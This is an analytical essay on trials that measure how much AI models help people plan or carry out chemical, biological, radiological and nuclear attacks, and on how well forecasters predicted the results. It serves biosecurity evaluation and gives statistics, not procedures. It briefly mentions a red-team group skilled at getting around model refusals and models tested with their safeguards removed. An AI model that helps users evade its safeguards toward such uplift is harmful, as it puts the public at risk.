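Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. For an estimated chance of success, that is 10 percentage points. Both conditions had to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift. The size requirement is useful because even a trivial gain can be statistically significant in a large enough trial. The 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts would have fallen just short of it, since 10% of the range from 1 to 10 is 0.9 points.

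Only the radiological plans met the rule, and the clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans written with AI from the start. For chemical weapons, AI improved the operational side of revised plans but not the technical side. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift.

A rule this strict produces few false alarms, but it can miss real effects. If AI greatly helped people write plans from scratch but not revise them, the uplift would not count as material. In at least one domain, one of these two kinds of uplift was positive and the other negative, and both were statistically significant. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore should not go into a safeguard model as zero uplift.

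The trial also shows that an AI's expertise is a poor predictor of uplift. Graders rated the AI's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. All four domains passed the 10% threshold that Gupta and colleagues had set for expert-level instruction, so an evaluation of the AI's answers alone would have flagged all of them, but only one showed material uplift.

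Amazon then added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested, but they don't give scores. Scores from before and after the changes would have let anyone modelling safeguards compare the unsafeguarded and safeguarded versions of the same model.

The table gives the main result of each trial in the form in which researchers measured it.

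| Trial | Participants | AI tested | What the score measures | Internet only → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two 2023 models with safeguards | Viability of a plan, 1–9 | 3.52 → 3.30 |
| OpenAI | 50 experts | GPT-4 without refusals | Accuracy of answers, 1–10 | Gain of 0.88 |
| OpenAI | 50 students | GPT-4 with safeguards | Accuracy of answers, 1–10 | Gain of 0.25 |
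| Anthropic | 33 biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Share of the maximum score | 0.37 → 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several 2025 models with safeguards | Share of answers correct | 5% → 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Pre-release Amazon model | Expert ratings of plans | Material uplift in one of four domains |

### What the graders are judging

Except in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the scores in these trials are mostly expert opinions about documents. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the graders can still be wrong about which plans would work. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments are projections, because nobody can test the plans.

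Graders can differ widely over the same plans. In the Amazon trial, experts in the science and experts in terrorist operations separately estimated each plan's chance of leading to the weapon's release. For AI-assisted biological plans, the scientists' average was 7% and the operational experts' was 25%. For the chance of mass casualties, the averages were 2.6% and 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower figure in each pair with thresholds based on past plots, 26% for release and 4% for mass casualties, and concluded that the biological plans fell below both. If they had used the operational experts' figures, the plans would have fallen just below the release threshold and far above the mass-casualty threshold.

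The grading procedure also affects the scores. At RAND, the experts first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss them and scored them again. The discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between the AI and internet-only teams. This does not bias the comparison if it affects all plans equally. But the plan from the team skilled at getting around refusals never went through the discussion, so its lead over the others comes partly from more lenient scoring.

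Any scoring rule also has to account for how one serious mistake can ruin a plan. RAND used the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which is the square root of their product. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its geometric mean was 2.37, lower than the ordinary average of 2.88, because a strong operational plan can't make up for biology that doesn't work. OpenAI's rubric was stricter, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part. Walsh points out that a participant who made one early error could therefore score about the same as someone who found nothing correct. Amazon's graders instead judged each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded.

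The same improvement can therefore produce quite different scores. For example, AI might help people with the later steps of a plan but not with the first, which most of them get wrong. The scores for the later steps would then rise under Amazon's rule, but most people's scores would hardly change under OpenAI's. Both scores would be valid measures of different things, but only OpenAI's reflects the need to get every step right.

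AI can also improve a document without making its author more capable. OpenAI suggested that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of AI-written text, since people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the written responses from participants with AI were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. Scoring tests with an answer key avoids this problem, because extra words don't raise the score on a multiple-choice question. Amazon addressed it by telling graders not to mark down short plans if the author could evidently have supplied the missing detail.

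### Why a ratio of scores is not a risk ratio

A safeguard model requires success rates, which plan scores don't measure. If people with AI score twice as high as people without it, their chance of success may have doubled, risen fiftyfold, or stayed the same.

Suppose graders score plans from 0 to 100, with the internet-only group averaging 30 and the AI group 60. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose too that a plan works only if it scores above a threshold that the trial does not measure. The ratio of average scores is 2, but the ratio of success rates depends on the threshold.

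| Score a plan needs to work | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 99.6% | 1.3 | 25 points |
| 45 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 | 68 points |
| 61 | 2% | 47% | 24 | 45 points |
| 75 | 0.1% | 16% | 118 | 16 points |

An analyst might believe that attackers succeed 2% of the time with the internet alone, mistake the score ratio for a risk ratio, and put the success rate with AI at 4%. With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, a perfect safeguard would then be worth $20 million a year. But if 2% of the internet-only plans are good enough, the required score is about 61, and 47% of the AI group's plans exceed it. The safeguard would then be worth about $450 million a year, more than twenty times as much.

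A rise in the average score can also overstate the risk that AI adds. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts worth ten points each, and one is so hard that everybody gets it wrong. AI could still double the average score from 30 to 60 by helping with the other parts. No plan in either group would work, so a safeguard would remove no risk.

OpenAI's results include both kinds of measure. The experts' average accuracy across all tasks rose by 0.88 points. Because the scale starts at 1, the average with GPT-4 was at most 1.88 times the average without it. But on one of the five tasks, as Marcus points out, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, a ratio of 4. That ratio isn't a reliable estimate either. It rests on five people, the 95% interval around the 12-percentage-point difference runs from about −6 to +31 points, and Marcus singled out the task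 after seeing the results.

Another defect of score ratios is that they depend on where the scale starts. Walsh describes the average score of RAND's most successful team as almost double that of the corresponding regular teams (5.24 against 2.81, a ratio of 1.9). If RAND had numbered its nine grades from 0 to 8 instead of 1 to 9, the same judgements would have given 4.24 and 1.81, a ratio of 2.3. Success rates don't have this problem, because zero always means that nobody succeeded.

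Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding in advance what counts as success and reporting how many people in each group achieve it. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since each answer is either right or wrong. But their success rate covers only answering questions, and an attacker has to do much more than answer questions. Setting a threshold on plan scores also produces a success rate, although experts have to judge where to set it.

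Amazon had graders estimate each plan's chance of success directly. With such estimates for both groups, an analyst could calculate a risk ratio without converting scores. But the ratio would still rest on expert predictions, and the two panels' estimates for biological plans differed by a factor of more than three.

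## Reading trials run in a laboratory

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work themselves and instruments show whether it succeeded, so nobody has to judge whether a plan would have worked. The largest public trial of this kind comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's 153 novices spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine people in total completed them, which is too few to tell whether AI made success less likely or doubled it.

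### How Active Site ran the trial

The participants came from the Boston area and were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff set goals but gave no instructions or technical help, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

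The AI group could use the web and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, the best of these included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available in August. The models ran without safety classifiers but may still have had refusal training, which is a separate safeguard, so they were close to pre-mitigation models but not necessarily identical to them. In the internet-only group, Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

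Hong and colleagues registered the primary endpoint before the trial began. To meet it, a participant had to complete all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know which participants had used AI.

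After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original level, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original one. The team did this before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen a threshold to favour one of them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The blinded assessment also limits how much any funder's interests could have affected the results.

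### Nine successes

Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Different outcomes for one or two people in each group could have reversed the result. The ratio would have been 1.23 with one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, and 1.97 with two more and two fewer.

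This is a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, with or without help, leaving too few successes to compare. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the internet-only rate, for a statistically significant gain. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would take about 315 people per group, four times the actual group size. The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than the team had assumed when planning it.

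"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against moderate uplift but stronger evidence against very large uplift. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. If AI had raised the success rate from 7% to 30%, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

Applying the highest plausible ratio to the observed internet-only rate overstates the largest uplift consistent with the trial. Multiplying the observed 6.6% by 2.62, the upper limit for the ratio, gives about 17%. That is a gain of nearly 11 points, well above the 6.9-point upper limit for the difference. A ratio as high as 2.62 fits the data only if the true internet-only rate is much lower than 6.6%, around 3%.

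### Results for the separate tasks

Single tasks were easier than the full sequence, so they provide more successes to compare. The rates below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, and the ratios come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
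| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold, but it came from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give a p-value roughly twice as high. Participants with AI also finished this task about six days sooner on average.

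Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This is the only significant difference in success rates that Hong and colleagues report. Its p-value is the smallest of twelve, for six outcomes in two sets of participants, and they did not correct for multiple tests. Comparing only those who kept attending also weakens the protection of random assignment, though 13 people dropped out of the group with AI and 12 out of the group without it.

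A safeguard model that multiplies the success rates of separate steps can understate the chance of completing them all. For the internet-only group in the table, the product of the three core rates is 1.2%, but 6.6% completed all three steps, about five times the product. One reason for the gap is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. That doesn't explain all of it, since the product of the cloning and virus rates alone is still only 2.2%. The same capable people also tended to succeed at every step.

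The AI group's lead disappeared in the full sequence because of the molecular cloning task. Fourteen people with AI and nine without it completed virus production, but only four of the 14 had also completed cloning, compared with five of the nine.

### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model estimates a skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an AI effect for each task. It assumes that the five AI effects are related, as if drawn from one distribution. The estimate for each task therefore moves towards the average of the others, which statisticians call borrowing strength, and it moves furthest for the tasks with the least data. For example, only 13 people succeeded at the RNA measurement, so the estimate for that task depends heavily on the results of the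 other four.

For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests that its slightly worse result on the full sequence was partly due to chance.

The abstract gives a different figure, 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is a prediction for a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, not an estimate for the primary endpoint. The primary endpoint's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.

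The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the registered result, because Hong and colleagues chose the method after the trial had produced an unclear result. They compared four versions of the statistical model and selected the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other versions gave similar pooled estimates, so this choice probably matters little. The decision to pool matters more, because it adds pipetting and RNA measurement, which were not part of the primary endpoint, and because five tasks are too few to show how much AI's effect varies between tasks. A plain average of the five observed ratios is about 1.25, so part of the pooled estimate of 1.42 comes from how the model is built.

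Still, the pooled estimate uses many more successes than the primary endpoint, which had nine. It is a reasonable guess at how much mid-2025 AI helped a novice with one laboratory task. It is a poorer guide to a whole project, because a large gain on one step helps little if another step is as hard as before.

### Progress short of success

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps, all except the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, the group can be ahead at every later step. Under a model that accounts for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending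 on the task.

The registered milestones, one partway through each task, show a similar but less consistent pattern. In cell culture, 75% of participants reached the milestone with AI, compared with 65% without it. The figures were 29% and 24% for cloning, and 18% and 9% for the RNA measurement. None of these differences was statistically significant. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone. The list of 22 steps uses a less demanding criterion at that point, and the AI group was ahead by that measure.

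Partial progress does not cause damage, so a safeguard model that counts only completed attacks would give it no value. Partial progress would matter if the people who got further later succeeded with more time, but an eight-week trial cannot show whether they would.

### How participants used the AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. Use varied widely, and a few people hardly used the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach manual techniques better than text.

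Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a sizeable benefit or none. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture, similar to the figure of about 1.8 for having access to AI.

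In the cloning task, the AI often gave wrong answers. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose last attempt used an approach that could have worked, and 12 who succeeded.

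The recount changes the explanation for the failures. If 56 people had the right approach and 12 succeeded, then 79% of them failed at the bench, which suggests that AI cannot make up for a lack of manual skill. If only 29 had the right approach, 59% of them failed at the bench, and many of the other failures began with a wrong choice that better advice could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts.

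Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials. If better advice had led all 60 to a workable approach, and 41% had succeeded, as 12 of the 29 who used one did, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach despite bad advice were likely more capable than the rest.

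### Two pilots with easier tasks

Two earlier pilots were much smaller, and many of their participants succeeded without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person trial from 2024 that used basic laboratory procedures. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well on all the tasks. This is a ceiling effect, because AI cannot do much to raise a success rate that is already close to 100%. The sample was also far too small. If the eight people were split evenly, even four successes with AI and one without would not have been a statistically significant difference.

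*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The risk ratio is 3, but if the AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

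After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with AI and three of five without it, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. However, the paper describes only one further success in the internet-only group, which would make that group's total two of five and the ratio 2. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices can do alone. The researchers call the study underpowered and say only that the results are consistent with uplift. A Los Alamos National Laboratory newsletter goes further, presenting the findings as showing ways AI can uplift novices.

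The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy and recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's trial shows the risk in that advice. A very hard task works well if AI helps a lot, because a rise from 0% to 30% is easy to detect. If AI helps only moderately, almost everyone in both groups fails and the trial detects no effect. A task that perhaps a third of people can complete with the internet alone could reveal either a large or a moderate effect.

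### Evidence on newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is more positive about AI in the laboratory. It states that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate the uplift. Motivation may also explain the link between use and success, since motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder.

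The institute reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This result measures planning, and the Active Site trial shows how much smaller the gain can be when people have to carry out the work.

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models, although Active Site has said it intends to run more trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its randomised evidence on laboratory work. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks on interpreting laboratory data. The tasks test AI agents rather than people using AI, so they do not measure uplift.

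The published laboratory results therefore come from novices with four hours of training in using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier AI. Participants in their trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The 5% to 7% who completed the core tasks showed that they had three separate skills, but not that they could make a virus from start to finish.

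## Scoring the forecasts against the laboratory result

Before anyone knew the outcome of Active Site's trial, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of 77 forecasters to predict what percentage of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

The forecasters were predicting the effect of models that already existed, because Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial.

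The last two columns of the table come from subtracting and dividing the medians. The domain experts are the biosecurity experts and virologists combined.

| | Internet only → with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% → 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% → 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| 47 domain experts | 20% → 40% | +20 points | 2.0 |
| 17 of them, the virologists | 30% → 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
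| Trial result (95% interval) | 6.6% → 5.2% | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Levels, differences and ratios

The panel's forecasts were worst for the success rates with AI. The median forecast of 27% was five times the actual rate. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The superforecasters' 16% was closer, but a true rate of 16% would produce four or fewer successes only about 0.3% of the time.

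Forecasts for the internet-only group were better. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 14%, so the panel's 12% could be right, but the virologists' 30% is too high. Active Site's decision to lower the threshold for virus production made success easier, so it can't explain why any of these forecasts were higher than the results.

The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is also well outside the 95% interval that Hong and colleagues report for the difference. The virologists' prediction of 10 points is outside it too, and the superforecasters' prediction of 8 is just outside. A prediction that AI would make no difference would have missed the measured difference by 1.4 points, a smaller error than any of the groups made.

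The panel's forecast of the ratio, however, was not clearly wrong. Its 2.25 is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. It is also inside the interval for the pooled estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), though near the top.

Both verdicts rest on the same nine successes. The panel's ratio of 2.25 is plausible only if its forecast of the internet-only rate was much too high. If the true internet-only rate for novices was 4%, that ratio would raise it to 9%, and the trial could easily have missed a gain of 5 points. If the true rate was 12%, the ratio would raise it to 27%, and the trial would probably have detected the gain.

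The panel's ratio falls inside the trial's interval, but that interval is so wide that it also includes AI cutting the success rate by two thirds. The trial gives an analyst good reason to reject the panel's success rate with AI and its percentage-point gain, but little evidence for or against its ratio.

### A ratio of medians is not a median of ratios

The 2.25 is the ratio of two medians, and it may not be what a typical forecaster believed. Suppose a panel has three members. One predicts a rise from 3% to 27%, another from 12% to 15%, and the last from 30% to 36%. The median is 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group, as in the real survey, so the ratio of medians is 2.25. But the three forecasters' own ratios are 9, 1.25 and 1.2, with a median of 1.25.

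The same thing can happen to differences. In this example the medians differ by 15 points, but the members' own predicted gains are 24, 3 and 6 points, with a median of 6. A gain of 6 points is inside the trial's interval. The typical forecaster may therefore have predicted a gain the trial cannot rule out, though this is not very likely. Parry and colleagues report medians for each group but no individual gains or ratios. Anyone running a similar survey should publish the median of each respondent's ratio and difference, because an analyst would use these in a safeguard model.

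The verdict on levels is safe from this problem, because each median there summarises answers to a single question.

### Who forecast best

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, the biosecurity experts were in the middle and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues warn that these comparisons are noisy because the groups are small. None of the differences they tested between groups was significant at the 5% level. The closest to significance was in forecasts of the AI group's success rate, which the virologists put at 40% and everyone else at 20% (p = 0.065). For the internet-only group, the superforecasters predicted 8% and the domain experts 20% (p = 0.73).

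That last p-value is surprisingly high for medians so far apart. The t-tests compared means, and a few extreme forecasts can bring two means closer together even when the medians differ widely. Parry and colleagues also randomly resampled the forecasters many times. The three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws, which is decent but not conclusive evidence for that order.

Another result from Parry and colleagues favours the superforecasters more strongly. They scored every respondent on 12 questions that the trial had settled, using a rule that rewards narrow, correct ranges. The best 15 respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologist reaching the top 15 would be about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues call the cut-off of 15 arbitrary, though they tried others. Superforecasters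 also have more practice at stating ranges, so the score partly reflects a skill that virologists rarely need.

It is hard to tell whether the superforecasters judged this trial well or simply tend to give low estimates. Nearly everybody guessed too high, so whoever guessed lowest was bound to do best. Superforecasters also gave lower estimates of biological risk than experts did in the 2022 tournament on long-term risks. A habit of guessing low would look like skill whenever a trial finds a smaller effect than expected, but it would produce poor forecasts when the effect is large.

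The virologists' predicted ratio of 1.33 almost exactly matches the pooled estimate of 1.32. They were the most accurate group on this measure, even though they did worst at predicting the success rates themselves. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. They may have overestimated novices because people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn, while still having a realistic idea of how much AI would add.

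The evidence is too thin to conclude that an analyst should ask virologists for ratios and superforecasters for levels. The virologists' forecasts came from only seventeen people, and the pooled estimate they match is very uncertain. A high expected unaided success rate also limits the ratio a forecaster can give. Someone who expects 30% to succeed unaided can forecast a ratio of at most 3.3.

### The same optimism set the size of the trial

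Active Site's researchers had been more optimistic than the panel. To decide how many participants to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Hong and colleagues derived these figures from pilot simulations of each task, assuming that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production.

| Task | Planned: internet only → with AI | Observed |
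|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

The team was almost exactly right about how many people would manage cell culture without AI, although Hong and colleagues write that this rate was much higher than anticipated. It was far off on the other two tasks, where the planned internet-only rates were more than three times the observed rates. The team also expected AI to produce the largest gain in cloning, where there was none, and the smallest in cell culture, where the measured gain was largest.

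For virus production, the planned ratio was 1.5 and the observed ratio was 1.54. Both planned success rates were far too high, but the errors largely cancelled out in the ratio, as they did in the virologists' forecasts. The interval for the observed ratio is 0.72 to 3.29, so the match may be luck.

With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test would have had a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The team aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts.

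A trial designed around the forecasters' numbers would have been larger. By the same formula, detecting the panel's predicted rise from 12% to 27% takes about 120 people per group, and detecting the superforecasters' predicted rise from 8% to 16% takes about 280. Detecting the virologists' predicted rise from 30% to 40% takes about 390, because a small gain is hard to detect when many people succeed anyway. At its actual size, the trial would have had only about a 45% chance of detecting the effect that the superforecasters predicted.

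Even 280 people per group might not have been enough. If the true internet-only success rate is 6.6% and the pooled ratio of 1.32 is correct, AI raises the rate to 8.7%, and a trial would need about 2,700 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year of full-time work, so a trial 35 times as large is unlikely. An easier task or a longer trial would be more practical ways to get more successes, and Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots to measure the starting rate first.

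An analyst reading such a trial should therefore look up the success rates that the researchers assumed before it began. If the actual internet-only rate was far below the assumed one, as it was here, the finding of "no significant difference" partly reflects that mistaken forecast.

### Software developers and the experts who misjudged them

Forecasters made a similar mistake about AI and programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

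The developers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%. Thirty-four economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. All three groups got the direction wrong, as the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer).

The experts were wrong even though Becker and colleagues had given them details of the trial's design, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI, and had offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The developers were still wrong after the trial, when they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Participants in Active Site's trial, by contrast, came to think less of the AI as the weeks passed.

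The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but the developers misjudged the difference AI would make. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown, since developers who expect AI to help may keep using it on tasks where it doesn't. The other four are the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions.

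This case is weaker evidence about misuse than the laboratory trial because it measured time rather than success, and its participants were experts, who have less to gain from advice than novices do. It is useful mainly because it shows experts in a different field overestimating AI's help in a trial that could measure the effect with some precision.

The result also reflects the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

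METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

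The original forecast of a 24% saving is inside the interval for the returning developers, but it was a forecast about older tools, so this doesn't make it right. It does show how quickly a correction for optimism can go out of date. The first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and an analyst who assumed the same a year later would probably have been too pessimistic.

The selection problem could also affect future uplift trials. As people come to depend on AI, those willing to spend weeks in an internet-only group may become less like everyone else.

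### What forecasts of other trials suggest

Two trials are too few to establish that forecasters generally expect too much. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses a much larger record, 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects posted on a public prediction website between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects, which include tests of cash grants, teacher training and voter campaigns.

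On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy, although academics did slightly better than non-academics. Some forecasters were consistently accurate across studies. Forecasters who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

Much of this fits the laboratory trial, where forecasters predicted too large a gain and specialist knowledge gave no visible advantage. Hong and colleagues draw the same parallel. It is limited because most of those projects tested social programmes, whose effects do not change every few months when a company releases a new model.

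DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts, which means moving them towards a more modest value before using them. They also give more weight to forecasters with a good record, and they propose using the adjusted forecasts to decide how large a trial should be. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the forecasts, even a small group's forecasts can help with this.

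Halving the panel's predicted gain of 15 points gives 7.5, still just above the trial's upper limit of 6.9. Taking the square root of the panel's ratio of 2.25, which moves it halfway to 1 on a logarithmic scale, gives 1.5, close to the pooled estimates of 1.32 and 1.42. But half is an arbitrary amount that happens to work here. Working out how far to shrink forecasts of AI uplift would require many pairs of forecasts and results, and biology so far has one good pair.

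Registering forecasts in advance is valuable even when they prove inaccurate. METR points out that people had disagreed strongly about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and the forecasts show this disagreement, with group medians from 8% to 30%. The trial narrowed it. Without the recorded forecasts, experts could also easily have said afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

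### Experts also expected AI to improve too slowly

Experts also sometimes underestimate what AI can do. Most respondents in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also achieved strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats, another capability in the survey, sooner than respondents expected.

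The superforecasters also made this error, expecting such capabilities to take until about 2030. If they do tend to predict small changes, that tendency made their forecasts more accurate for the laboratory trial but less accurate here.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would know enough to answer expert questions, then overestimated how much that knowledge would help a novice at the bench. By mid-2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters who knew this may have assumed that the scores would carry over to the laboratory, and so expected too much.

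A forecast of uplift depends on how fast AI improves and how much it helps novices, and errors in these two estimates can partly cancel. Suppose someone expects AI to match top virologists in 2032 and then to triple novices' success in the laboratory. They would predict little uplift for 2026. If AI reaches that level in 2025 but raises success by only a third, their forecast for 2026 may be nearly right even though both estimates were wrong. Correcting only one of them could make the forecast worse. An analyst who lowers every expert estimate because the laboratory trial found less uplift than expected would also lower the estimates of how fast AI improves, which have been too low.

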